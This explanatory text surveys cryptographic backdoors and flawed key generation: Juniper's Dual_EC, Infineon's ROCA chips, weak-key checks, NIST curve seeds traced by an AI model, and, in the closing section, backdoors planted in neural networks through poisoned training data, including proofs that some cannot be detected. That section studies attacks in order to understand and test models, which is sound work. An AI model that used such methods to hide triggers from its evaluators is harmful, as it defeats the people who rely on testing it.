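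Juniper's first repair restored its own Q and kept Dual_EC. The company agreed to remove the generator only after the press covered the researchers' findings. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" and said that Dual_EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. Dual_EC may have played no part in how the hackers got in, but once they were inside, it let them break the encryption by changing little more than one constant. Checkoway and colleagues note that adding a backdoor to software that doesn't already have one generally takes far more invasive changes, which are easier to detect.

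Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributed the 2012 change to APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government. It relied on an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. CyberScoop reported that the US government had published no assessment of who was responsible.

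Bloomberg also reported that Juniper adopted Dual_EC because the Department of Defense had made it a condition of some future contracts, and that some of the company's engineers had been concerned. Its sources were a former US intelligence official and three Juniper employees. Juniper has confirmed only that it added the generator "at the request of a customer", according to *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, from Representative Stephen Lynch's office.

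The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had a "lessons learned" report on Dual_EC, but later said it could not find the report. Checkoway and colleagues could not learn from the software alone how Juniper had made its Q. They thought the company's source-code history, bug reports and old emails might contain the answer, but Juniper has not made them public.

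## ROCA and the certified chips that made weak keys, 2012 to 2017

From 2012 at the latest, security chips from the German company Infineon Technologies generated RSA keys that an outsider could break. Governments put these chips in identity cards, and manufacturers built them into laptops and the small tokens that people use to log in or sign software. German certifiers had approved the chips for uses that need the highest security.

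Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and colleagues elsewhere found the flaw and named it ROCA, for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack". The chips used a poor method for turning random numbers into primes, which left a pattern in every public key. Anyone who knew the pattern could recognise it in a single key. The flaw did not come from a shortage of random data, as in Debian's case, or from a secret number, as in Dual_EC.

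### A shortcut for finding primes

A computer usually finds a large prime by picking a random number, testing it, and trying others until one passes. A 1,024-bit RSA key needs two 512-bit primes, and only about one in 355 numbers of that size is prime. Each test takes noticeable time on a smart card's small processor, so card makers look for ways to test fewer numbers.

Infineon called its shortcut Fast Prime. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the idea dates from 2000, and the company began using it about ten years later after thorough reviews. Infineon kept the method secret, but Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out the form of its primes from the keys alone:

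p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Here "mod M" means the remainder after division by M, a fixed product of the first several primes. For 2,048-bit keys, these are the first 126 primes, from 2 to 701. Only k and a differ from one generated prime to the next.

The number 65,537 is prime and shares no factor with M, so no number of this form is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or any other prime that went into M. The chip therefore never has to test multiples of those primes. For a 1,024-bit key, this improves the odds that a candidate is prime from one in 355 to about one in 34.

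This construction greatly reduced the primes' entropy, because M is almost as long as the prime. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits and M has 219. That leaves 37 bits for k, and the different values of a add only 62 more, so the prime has 99 bits of entropy. The same calculation gives about 309 bits of entropy for each 1,024-bit prime in a 2,048-bit key.

Even 99 bits of randomness allows far too many primes for an attacker to list, whereas anyone could list Debian's possible keys. Infineon's keys were still vulnerable because so much of each prime followed a known rule. In 1996, Don Coppersmith published a method for recovering a whole prime from about half its bits. Nemec and colleagues adapted it to primes of Infineon's form, and their version needs only the public key.

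### The pattern in the public key

Division by 11 shows how the pattern arises. Dividing 65,537 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, and its successive powers leave 1, 10, 1, 10 and so on. Since M is a multiple of 11, adding k × M doesn't change the remainder, so every Infineon prime leaves either 1 or 10. The public number is the product of two such primes, so it also leaves 1 or 10.

When divided by 11, ordinary keys leave each remainder from 1 to 10 about equally often, so about one in five would fit the pattern by chance. The chance that ten ordinary keys would all fit it is about one in ten million. Someone who had checked the remainders of a handful of Infineon's public keys would therefore have had good reason to be suspicious.

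Some other divisors are more revealing. Dividing one of Infineon's keys by 37 can leave a remainder of only 1, 10 or 26, out of 36 possibilities. The earlier example of a public key, 3,233, leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, so it fits the pattern for 11 by chance. But it leaves 14 when divided by 37, so it cannot be the product of two primes of Infineon's form.

The researchers' test in effect combines all the primes in M by checking whether the public number leaves the same remainder as some power of 65,537 when divided by M. For 512-bit keys, powers of 65,537 leave only about 2⁶² of the 2²¹⁶ possible remainders, so a random key passes with a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁴, or less than one in 10⁴⁶. The test takes microseconds. It flagged all of the 3 million keys tested from Infineon's library and none of the million from OpenSSL.

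### The study of 60 million keys

The discovery grew out of research on whether a public key reveals which program or device made it. Švenda, Nemec and colleagues (2016), in *The Million-Key Question*, generated more than 60 million key pairs with 22 software libraries and 16 types of smart card. They could read the source code of most of the libraries, but the cards' code was secret, so they studied the keys, the time each key took to generate and the power the card used. A typical card needed two to three weeks to make a million short keys, and the team ran up to 20 card readers at once.

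They found seven design choices that leave traces in public keys, most of them harmless. OpenSSL, for example, rejects a prime if it is one more than a multiple of 3, so its public numbers always leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, while about half of other keys' numbers leave 2. The researchers combined such traces into a fingerprint and sorted the 38 sources into 13 groups. On average, they identified the right group for 40 percent of single keys and for 85 percent of batches of ten keys from one source.

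Infineon's card stood out because its primes were unevenly spread among the possible remainders on division by small numbers, and the researchers could not match its method to any known algorithm. Yet the primes passed standard statistical tests of randomness once the researchers had trimmed the first and last bits. The card's raw random numbers failed some of these tests, because certain 16-bit patterns appeared 37 percent less often than they should, but the random number generator was not the cause of ROCA.

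Švenda and colleagues concluded in August 2016 that the keys they had tested generally contained enough entropy to resist known factoring attacks. They had seen a symptom of ROCA without recognising how serious it was. CRoCS's disclosure page, *ROCA* (2017), dates the discovery of the flaw itself to the end of January 2017. The team reported it to Infineon on 1 February and agreed to wait eight months before disclosing it publicly. On 16 October the team announced the flaw and released the test, and two weeks later it published the full paper.

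Nemec and colleagues never saw Infineon's code, but they exported many private keys from the cards and so could study the primes directly. An outsider with only public keys would have had less to work with, although the researchers say the structure can be recovered from those too.

### How much it cost to break a key

The paper estimates how long an attacker would need in the worst case with one core of a 2014 server processor, and how much it would cost to rent computers from Amazon instead. The average is half the worst case.

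| Key length | Time on one processor core | Cost of rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97.1 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 140.8 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.84 × 10²⁵ years | $8.13 × 10²⁷ |
| 4,096 bits | 1.28 × 10⁹ years | $3.66 × 10¹¹ |

An attacker can divide the work among many processors. Infineon calculated that 600 of them would find a 2,048-bit private key in about a month on average.

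The researchers broke randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1,024 bits. They considered random 2,048-bit keys too expensive to break, so they generated 137,000 of them on a card, used the exported primes to pick the 24 that would be quickest to break, and broke each within a week. They extrapolated their estimate for a typical 2,048-bit key from such runs. The estimate soon proved too high, as SecurityWeek's *Experts Find Faster Way to Exploit Infineon Chip Crypto Flaw* reported.

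Longer keys were not always safer. For example, a 1,280-bit key was harder to break than a 2,048-bit one. Infineon used the same M for 2,048-bit and 3,072-bit keys, so the known rule covered a smaller share of the longer primes. For 4,096-bit keys it switched to a larger M, which made them easier to break than 3,072-bit keys, though breaking them was still far from practical.

### Identity cards, laptops and tokens

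CRoCS had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys by October 2017 and thought the true number might be a hundred or even a thousand times higher. Counting was difficult because few countries publish the keys on their citizens' cards.

Estonia was an exception because it has a public directory. Nemec and colleagues looked up the identity cards of 130,152 randomly chosen citizens and found 71,417 vulnerable keys, or 55 percent. All 4,414 cards they checked from Estonia's e-residency programme for foreigners were vulnerable, but none of the 30,471 mobile-phone identities were. Estonians use the cards to sign documents, manage companies and vote online, and anyone who computed a card's private key could impersonate its owner.

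The Estonian government learned of the problem from the Czech researchers in late August 2017, according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*. Former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves complained that neither Infineon nor the card maker Gemalto had told Estonia, although Infineon had known since February. Infineon says in *Information on software update of RSA key generation function* that it immediately informed its "related customers". Both statements could be true if Infineon told the firms that bought its chips but those firms did not tell the governments that bought the cards.

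Estonia suspended the affected certificates in November and issued replacements. By the middle of the month, the cards worked online only with new certificates, according to the European digital rights group EDRi. The Estonian software company Cybernetica helped with the case, and its *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* recommends that the country depend less on a single identity system and become able to update and replace cards faster. In Spain, police deactivated the certificates on identity cards produced since April 2015, and a news site predicted that the flaw could affect more than 17 million cards.

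In laptops, the flaw affected the trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and can sign a statement of which software the computer started. The researchers examined 41 laptop models and found a vulnerable TPM in 10. An attacker who broke a TPM's signing key could forge these statements and run altered software unnoticed. Someone who stole a laptop might also be able to decrypt its disk, though the researchers did not try this.

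The researchers also warned about the endorsement key, which is built into each TPM at the factory and identifies it as genuine. Infineon says this key was not at risk because the company used the slower method to generate endorsement keys during production.

Other affected keys belonged to people who sign software or encrypt email. The researchers found 447 on GitHub, 237 of them short enough to break in practice, and some gave access to very popular projects. They also found 2,892 affected keys for PGP, an email encryption system, and a third were breakable. Many of the PGP keys seem to have come from the Yubikey 4, a security token. They found no vulnerable keys among the main certificate authorities that browsers trust or in the 13 payment cards they could test.

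Manufacturers could repair many TPMs with a software update. Smart cards often store their code in memory that nobody can change after production, so owners had to replace the card, use another type of key, or generate an RSA key elsewhere and load it onto the card. The flaw affected only how the chip generated RSA keys, so a well-made key from elsewhere was safe on the same chip.

### What the certifiers examined

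Infineon's chip and its RSA library had passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products. The maker writes a document stating what its product should protect and against whom, and an approved laboratory examines the product against that document at a level of thoroughness from 1 to 7. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, first certified the chip in September 2012. It later renewed the certificate at level 6 for a version that included RSA library 1.02.013 (BSI, 2015). Nemec and colleagues think the flaw probably began in that version of the library.

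The laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, repeated many of Infineon's tests and added its own. It inspected the chip's layout and tried to break into it, by physical tampering and by methods that leave the chip intact. It concluded that the chip could withstand attackers with "high attack potential". The library had defences against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its calculations to extract a key.

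A ROCA attacker needs only the public key, not access to the chip. The evaluation included the library, but BSI, citing a German law, stated that the results did not include a rating of cryptographic algorithms suitable for encryption and decryption. It is unclear whether this exclusion covered how the library chose primes. Infineon says that BSI certified the Fast Prime function and that nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification.

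The 2015 evaluation reused some results from 2012. The BSI cautioned that attack methods evolve, limited the certificate to five years, and recommended more frequent reassessment, for instance every year, to anyone who needed up-to-date results. Reassessment would have helped only if the new evaluators had looked for something the previous ones missed.

Some affected devices also had certificates under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic products. According to Nemec and colleagues, one of its rules requires the numbers just below and just above each prime to each have a prime factor of at least 101 bits. This blocks two older factoring methods. But a prime can meet the requirement and still have Infineon's form, because the rule doesn't govern how many different primes a device can produce.

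Nemec and colleagues blame secrecy for much of the delay. They argue that the Common Criteria even reward secrecy, because a product scores better if its design is hard for attackers to obtain. They also write that Infineon supplied the library for certification only as object code, a machine-readable form that is hard for people to study. But the passage they cite lists object code as the form in which Infineon delivered the library with the product, and that doesn't establish what the laboratory was allowed to see.

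After the disclosure, Infineon developed a new version of the function with the researchers, its customers and the BSI, and submitted it for certification. *Comparing certificates*, an entry in sec-certs' database of security certifications, shows that the chip's November 2020 certificate still covered either the old library, version 1.02.013, or a newer one. The entry does not show whether customers could still use the old version to generate RSA keys.

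### Whether anyone could have noticed earlier

Infineon says the researchers found the flaw with "advanced mathematical methods" they had newly developed, and that shortcuts for finding primes are common practice. The security company RSA, which had itself made Dual_EC the default in BSAFE, defended Infineon in *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), arguing that Infineon had probably been diligent and correctly implemented an approach whose subtle flaw was only discovered later.

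A reviewer with the formula could have counted the possible values of k and a without any new mathematics, and would have seen that a 256-bit prime had only 99 bits of entropy. The count would not have proved that the keys were breakable, but it would have justified asking a specialist. The attack itself was new and took skill to find, although Coppersmith's method was already well over a decade old when the first affected chips appeared.

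In 2006, Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier published a similar but safer shortcut for smart cards, which loses only about half a bit of entropy. It picks a new random value each time, whereas Infineon's library always used 65,537. Nemec and colleagues found that their attack does not work against Joye and Paillier's method, and concluded that developers should follow existing standards without modifying them. Infineon may not have modified this method, since the company dates the foundations of Fast Prime to 2000.

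Every public key from the faulty library contained a pattern that revealed the flaw. Before the researchers published that pattern in 2017, an inspector would have had to guess which property to measure, and the usual randomness tests measured others. Afterward, anyone could check a key without knowing which chip had produced it. Owners could find their weak keys, and certificate authorities later had to reject such keys. Attackers could use the same check to choose which keys were worth the cost of breaking.

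However, the check detects only this pattern. Nemec and colleagues warn that a small change to the method, such as using numbers other than 65,537, would hide the pattern without necessarily making the keys safe. They also searched more than 100 million certificates, most of them from web servers, and found just 15 keys with the pattern, almost all connected to industrial monitoring systems. Most of these keys began with digits that the Infineon chips they tested never produce, which suggests that other software was choosing primes in the same way.

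## How cryptography began to check the making of keys and constants, 2008 to 2026

Once researchers had published the patterns behind the Debian bug and ROCA, anyone could recognise the affected keys and refuse them. Guarding against a fault whose pattern nobody knows yet requires evidence about the generation process. Cryptographers have several ways to provide it, from filmed ceremonies to mathematical proofs about code, and each covers only part of the process.

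### Rejecting known weak keys

Browsers trust a website's public key because a certificate authority has signed it. The authorities and browser makers agree on their rules in the CA/Browser Forum, whose *Ballot SC-73* (2024) updated the rules on weak and compromised keys. Since 15 November 2024, authorities have had to reject Debian weak keys, keys with the ROCA pattern, and keys whose two primes are too close together. One draft dropped the mention of Debian keys, but a later one restored it.

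A public number is easy to factor when its two primes are close together, as the small example 3,233 shows. Its square root is just under 57, and 57 squared is 3,249, which is 16 more than 3,233. Since 16 is the square of 4, the primes are 57 − 4 and 57 + 4, or 53 and 61. If the difference had not been a square, the next number to try would have been 58. Pierre de Fermat described this method in the 17th century. It is far too slow for large primes picked at random, and authorities must reject any key that it breaks within 100 rounds.

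The CA/Browser Forum publishes a collection of Debian's weak private keys to help certificate authorities recognise them. According to the Forum's *Debian weak keys*, the format of Debian's original blocklist worked only for RSA.

A key that passes these checks is free of three known faults but may have others. The rules also bind only the authorities that issue website certificates. They don't cover login keys or email-signing keys, and researchers were still finding Debian's weak keys among these in 2024 and 2025.

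### A test of half a billion Android keys

Google has looked for weak keys on a much larger scale. *DROIDCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) reports cryptographic tests on about 600 million Android devices. The tests ran from 5 March to 6 May 2024 through Google's Play Integrity service, which checks whether a device is genuine and unmodified. In sessions of at most one second, a program had each device generate test keys, then sign and encrypt with them. It collected the results but not the private keys, which the devices are designed not to release.

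The researchers ran 16 tests on 505 million RSA keys and found 94 weak ones, or about one in 5.4 million. They also ran four tests on 526.2 million elliptic-curve keys and found no weak ones. Among the RSA keys that Kilgallin and Vasko collected from the internet, one in 172 was weak.

Eight of the weak keys came from one Marvell chip. Their "primes" were not prime, and the devices could not use the keys. The other 86 came from devices with Google's Tensor chip and outdated software, and most of the bits in their primes were zero. Google had already fixed that fault in 2022. As with ROCA, these keys came from hardware meant to give extra protection, in this case a separate security processor. Moghimi and colleagues describe processors of this type as Common Criteria certified.

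None of the 505 million keys was on the list of Debian weak keys, and the researchers found no shared primes. The ROCA test flagged two keys, but both were among the 94 that the researchers traced to the Marvell and Google chips.

Problems were more common in the random numbers that devices use when they sign. ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of DSA, also needs a fresh secret number for each signature. Normally nobody outside the device can see that number, so the researchers loaded a private key they already knew onto the device, which let them calculate the number from each signature. They sorted the results into 48,004 groups, mostly by device model, and 30 groups, covering 20 of the 434 chip types tested, failed statistical tests of randomness. The chip maker MediaTek replied that the problems were in products whose security software came from other companies.

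Even at this scale, the tests could catch only numbers with a visible statistical pattern and keys with a previously described fault, so a generator like Dual_EC would have passed.

### Key ceremonies

Anyone who has a certificate authority's root key can issue certificates for any website. The CA/Browser Forum therefore has rules for how an authority generates that key. Staff must write a script in advance and follow it. An independent auditor must watch, or the authority must film the whole process. The auditor then reports whether staff followed the script.

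ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, holds similar ceremonies for the key at the top of the system that protects those names from forgery. It generated the first key in June 2010 in front of volunteers from the internet community. It publishes the scripts, logs and recordings of its ceremonies.

Witnesses to a key ceremony can confirm who was in the room and which commands they entered, but they cannot watch the random numbers being chosen, because the key would then no longer be secret. A sealed device picks the numbers, and everyone present has to trust it. A ceremony that used a chip with Infineon's flawed library could have followed its script perfectly and still produced a weak key.

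An authority can at least test the public key afterwards. Minutes of the CA/Browser Forum record a proposal to require weak-key tests on the authorities' own keys, as well as their customers', before anyone signs them. One member agreed to draft the text.

### Validating the source of entropy

Official tests of random number generators used to focus on output. In *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG*, Ye, Green and colleagues (2017) complained that validators relied mainly on statistical tests and on comparing output with known answers. In January 2018, NIST published detailed requirements for the physical source of entropy, and in 2022 it began to certify these sources separately.

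A manufacturer must now explain why its source should be unpredictable and provide a million samples of the raw noise, taken before a cryptographic function has smoothed it. This is close to what Saarinen wanted evaluators to have. Evaluators estimate the source's min-entropy by up to ten methods and credit it with no more than the lowest estimate.

NIST also requires 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 restarts, to detect sources that give the same output after every restart, as Heninger and colleagues' imitation router did. The source must also monitor its output while in use and raise an alarm if that output gets stuck on one value.

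The estimates mean little unless the samples are raw noise, because output from a good pseudorandom generator with a known seed would also score well. The evaluators therefore still need to understand the hardware.

Certifying the source also doesn't check how software uses the entropy. Debian's computers had plenty of it, but OpenSSL threw it away. Moghimi and colleagues make the same point about phones, where software can misuse the output of a strong, certified generator.

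### Randomness from a second party

In 2013, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues proposed that a device with a poor source of randomness could get more from an outside entropy authority, which then signs the resulting key. The device doesn't need to know whether its own source is good. If it is, taking part does no harm, because even a dishonest authority learns nothing useful about the key.

The designers imagined many public entropy authorities, run by companies, universities and others. Certificate authorities would refuse any key without an entropy authority's signature, and a cautious owner could use several entropy authorities in case one was dishonest.

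The scheme needs one private exchange between the device and the authority, and no design can avoid this. A device with no entropy of its own always responds to the same messages in the same way, so an eavesdropper who recorded the authority's messages could replay them to an identical device and get the same key.

Unlike this protocol, an earlier one by Ari Juels and Jorge Guajardo prevents malformed keys, such as those with a public number made from more than two primes. But it needs about 25 times as many of the most demanding calculations.

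Developers have used shared randomness for constants too. In 2023, the cryptocurrency network Ethereum generated a set of constants from more than 140,000 contributions of randomness. Like the points in Dual_EC, those constants are related by a secret number that would let anyone who knew it cheat. But nobody can reconstruct that number if at least one contributor destroyed their share.

Such protocols are easy to get wrong. The conference version of the entropy authority paper contained an error in its DSA protocol and in the protocol's security proof. The researchers corrected both in a later version.

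### Machine-checked proofs of generator code

A computer can check a proof more strictly than a human reader. Ye and colleagues used Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. They applied it to the mbedTLS software library's implementation of HMAC-DRBG, a generator that NIST had standardised alongside Dual_EC. A mathematician had already published a proof of the generator's security on paper, but had called several important steps "easy to see" and had not linked the proof to any actual program.

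The new proof combined three results. The researchers proved that no practical attacker could tell the algorithm's output from random numbers, given standard assumptions about the hash function it uses. They also proved that the mbedTLS code computes exactly that algorithm. An existing proof about a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor, then extended the guarantee to the instructions that run. The result covers a combination of mbedTLS and OpenSSL, because the proof for one component used OpenSSL's code.

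Attempting a machine-checked proof can also expose a bad design. When Adam Petcher, one of the researchers, tried to construct one for Dual_EC, he reached a statement that could not be proved, which revealed the weakness.

The proof for HMAC-DRBG assumes that the generator's initial state is perfectly random. It doesn't cover the security of the steps that seed and reseed the generator, where the Debian bug and the router failures occurred. For those steps, the researchers point to Entroscope, a tool that searches code for places where entropy gets lost during seeding, and say it would have detected the Debian bug. The proof also doesn't cover timing leaks or the risk that two copies of a running program produce the same numbers.

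Users of the proof still have to trust that the theorem expresses the property they care about and that it describes the processor's instructions correctly. They must also trust the core of Coq, the compiler that built Coq, and the compiler that built that compiler.

### Thompson's compiler and reproducible builds

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the danger of that last item in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler with two hidden changes. One added a backdoor whenever the compiler compiled the program that checks users' passwords. The other inserted both changes into the new compiler whenever the compiler compiled a clean copy of its own source code. The source code of both programs could then contain no trace of the changes, and each new version of the compiler would still receive both from the one that built it. Thompson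 concluded that you can't trust code you did not entirely create yourself.

Most people run software that somebody else compiled, so they rarely know whether it matches the published source code. They can't just compile the source again and compare, because ordinary builds of the same source differ in trivial ways. For example, a compiler may insert the current time or process files in a different order.

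Debian's developers began a systematic effort in 2013 to remove such differences, and many other projects have joined them. When a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Several people can then build a program independently and compare their files' fingerprints. If an intruder has tampered with the official build server, the official file won't match theirs.

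A matching build shows that the program came from the stated source code and tools, but either could be faulty. Debian's 2006 edit was in the source, so every untampered build would have contained the same flaw. Builders who all used Thompson's compiler would also produce matching programs.

David A. Wheeler published a remedy for the compiler problem in 2005. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is honest and its builds are reproducible, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler's executable. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways to escape this test.

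### The unexplained seeds of the NIST curves

To repeat a build, people need to know what went into it. For some of the most widely used constants in cryptography, that knowledge was missing for more than a quarter of a century. NIST published them in 2000 as part of a standard for digital signatures. They define five elliptic curves, named P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521, each made up of the points that satisfy

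y² = x³ − 3x + b

where the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime p. The number in each curve's name is the length of p in bits. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, nearly all values of b should give a secure curve, but somebody might in principle choose one that does not.

To prevent this, the standard derives b by hashing a number called a seed. These seeds are printed in the standard, so they are public, unlike the seed used to generate a private key. Hashing stops a designer from choosing b directly, but a designer who knew of some rare weakness could still try seeds until one produced a weak curve.

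The NSA supplied the seeds and did not explain where they came from. People became more suspicious of the seeds after the Snowden documents drew attention to Dual_EC. In September 2014, Daniel Bernstein emailed Jerry Solinas of the NSA to ask about their origin. Solinas replied that the seeds were hashes of a humorous English message whose exact wording was lost.

Accounts of the message varied. One, in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), suggests "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" or "Bob and Jerry rule", and adds that Bob Reiter, who wrote the code, didn't remember the details either. Another, which Valsorda quotes in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, gives it as "Jerry deserves a raise." In that version, Solinas's computer was replaced or upgraded soon afterwards, and he later tried every similar phrase he could think of without finding a match.

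Solinas died in early 2023. That October, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda and colleagues offered $12,288 for the original inputs, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity. Valsorda advised people to search for English sentences combined with a counter, but warned that the second-hand memories might be wrong.

### How an AI model traced them

Anthropic employees were among those who had searched for the phrase without success. In October 2026, one of them gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's model Claude. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee did not mention the passphrase theory. The model solved it in under 30 minutes.

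*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the search. Claude guessed that the seeds came from a random number function in standard 1990s software, and wrote a program to look for signs of one. Some of the seeds had a zero at the start of every 32-bit block, which would happen by chance only once in 5,810 cases. The common function lrand48 produces this pattern because it returns 31 bits at a time.

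That function's internal state is a 48-bit number. At each step it multiplies the number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 48 bits of the result. The seeds of the five prime curves preserved less of each output, so Claude used a standard mathematical technique to recover the state from what remained. The function can be run backwards as easily as forwards, so Claude traced it back to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock, in seconds since the start of 1970.

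The program had then produced 20 bytes at a time and tried each group as a seed until it found a usable curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote a separate version of the procedure and got the published seeds:

| Curve | Clock reading (UTC) | Position of the published seed | Usable seeds passed over before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
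| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

The same method reproduced five more seeds from an earlier industry standard. Coincidence can't explain these matches, because the function has a 48-bit state and can produce at most 2⁴⁸ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. An unrelated seed would have at most a 1 in 2¹¹² chance of being among them.

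Anthropic's team claimed the full bounty and donated it to the Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit that runs the certificate authority Let's Encrypt. The donation was $36,864 (Robinson, 2026, *A Good Day for Cryptography*).

The replay therefore showed that the people who had done the work had misremembered it. Everyone who searched for a joke phrase was relying on testimony that was honest but wrong. The replay was possible only because the NSA's engineers had used a weak generator with a guessable starting value. If they had used a secure generator and lost its secret seed, nobody could have reconstructed what they did. So a developer who wants others to be able to replay a training run has to save the seed at the time of the run.

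### Why a clock reading lowers suspicion

A program that makes private keys would have a serious flaw if it started from the clock, because a year has only about 31.5 million seconds and an attacker who knew the year could try them all. Using the clock does no harm here because everyone who uses P-256 uses the same curve, and its seed was always public. The only concern was whether the NSA had picked the seeds to get weak curves.

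The clock limits how much picking the agency could have done. Valsorda calculated its freedom generously, supposing that it could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998 and then any of the first 16 usable curves:

63,072,000 seconds × 16 ≈ 1.01 billion ≈ 2³⁰

With about a billion choices, or 30 bits of freedom, the NSA could have expected to find a weak curve only if at least about one curve in a billion had the weakness. In 2015, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that academic researchers would probably have discovered any weakness the NSA could have exploited in this way. In 2017, Bernstein and Tanja Lange described to them a technique that might have targeted a much smaller class of weak curves, but it needed 70 bits of freedom. Valsorda concludes that the NSA could not have used the technique with only 30 bits.

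A weak curve would also have been a poor backdoor for the NSA, because exploiting it would not have required a secret number, as Dual_EC's backdoor does. Anyone who discovered the weakness could have used it, including against the US government.

The replay shows that each seed follows from a particular clock reading, but it can't show that nobody tried other readings first. Cook writes that Anthropic's researchers showed that the curves had no backdoor, which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. According to Owen, Anthropic concluded that a deliberate backdoor is now much less plausible. Most researchers already trusted the curves, and Anthropic told users that they didn't need to change anything.

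### What is still unexplained

The program's developers rejected some seeds that the written standard would have allowed. It is fairly clear that one of their unwritten rules was to discard any curve whose number of points was longer in bits than p. Even with this rule, Valsorda's replay finds 21 usable seeds, and the standards contain only 10 of them.

Nobody has found a rule that separates those 10 from the other 11. For three of the five NIST curves, the published seed was the first usable one. For P-256, the 876th seed would have worked, but the program went on to the 1,842nd. Anthropic considers it implausible that anyone used so few rejections to select weakened curves, and Valsorda's estimate of 30 bits already accounts for these rejections.

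Some other constants in the standard, which includes a second, now little-used family of curves built on a different type of arithmetic, also lack an explanation. According to Owen, four of that family's seeds lead back to clock readings from February 1984, long before the project began. Doubling the readings gives 17 April 1998, so the program may have halved the time for some reason. One seed in the family remains untraced, as do most of the base points, the fixed points from which users of a curve calculate their public keys. Anthropic did trace six base points from 1997 to a software library by the mathematician Arjen Lenstra.

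Valsorda suggests two possible causes for the rejected seeds, neither confirmed. The program may have used the same random number function while checking each curve, and so skipped some candidates, although the gaps between them are irregular. Or one of its checks may have had a bug that gave the wrong answer half the time. Ordinary software can now do these checks in minutes, but in 1997 they were at the limit of what anyone could compute.

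## What tests of a finished AI model can miss

In their 2017 paper *BadNets*, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg showed that someone can hide a fault in a neural network by adding bad examples to its training data. They trained a network to recognise American traffic signs, but labelled photographs of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. The finished network read ordinary signs about as well as an honestly trained one, but mistook more than 90 percent of stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs. The fault could also survive retraining. After they adapted the network to Swedish signs, the sticker still lowered its accuracy by an average of 25 percent.

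The network passed ordinary accuracy tests because the test photographs had no stickers. More random tests help only if the trigger is common enough to appear in them. If one input in a billion triggers a hidden behaviour, a million random tests have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, and a trainer can choose a much rarer trigger.

Over the next few years, some researchers published ways to detect such backdoors, and others published backdoors that escaped detection. Neither group could show that it had won, because "undetectable" meant only that known methods had failed to find the backdoor.

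### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines undetectable backdoors and proves that they exist. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it withheld from the company. But the company may have built the model so that it approves any application after a tiny change, such as to a few digits of the requested amount. The company could then charge applicants for making that change.

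An honest training method takes the data and returns a classifier h, which gives each input one of two answers, written +1 and −1. A dishonest method returns a different classifier, g, along with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

g(x′) = −g(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell g from h noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key. Black-box undetectability requires only that black-box tests fail. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because tests must fail even when the tester has a complete description of the model.

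The black-box theorem covers every method of training a classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. A tester without the key cannot find even one input for which the tampered model and the original give different answers, so the tampered model scores just as well on accuracy tests. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor does not help the tester make new ones. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor would stay hidden from someone who reads the model's code.

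The white-box theorems do guarantee this, but for far fewer models. They cover two types of network, each with a single hidden layer between input and output. For one type, known as random Fourier features, the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some new encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. For the other, the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a certain faint pattern planted in random data.

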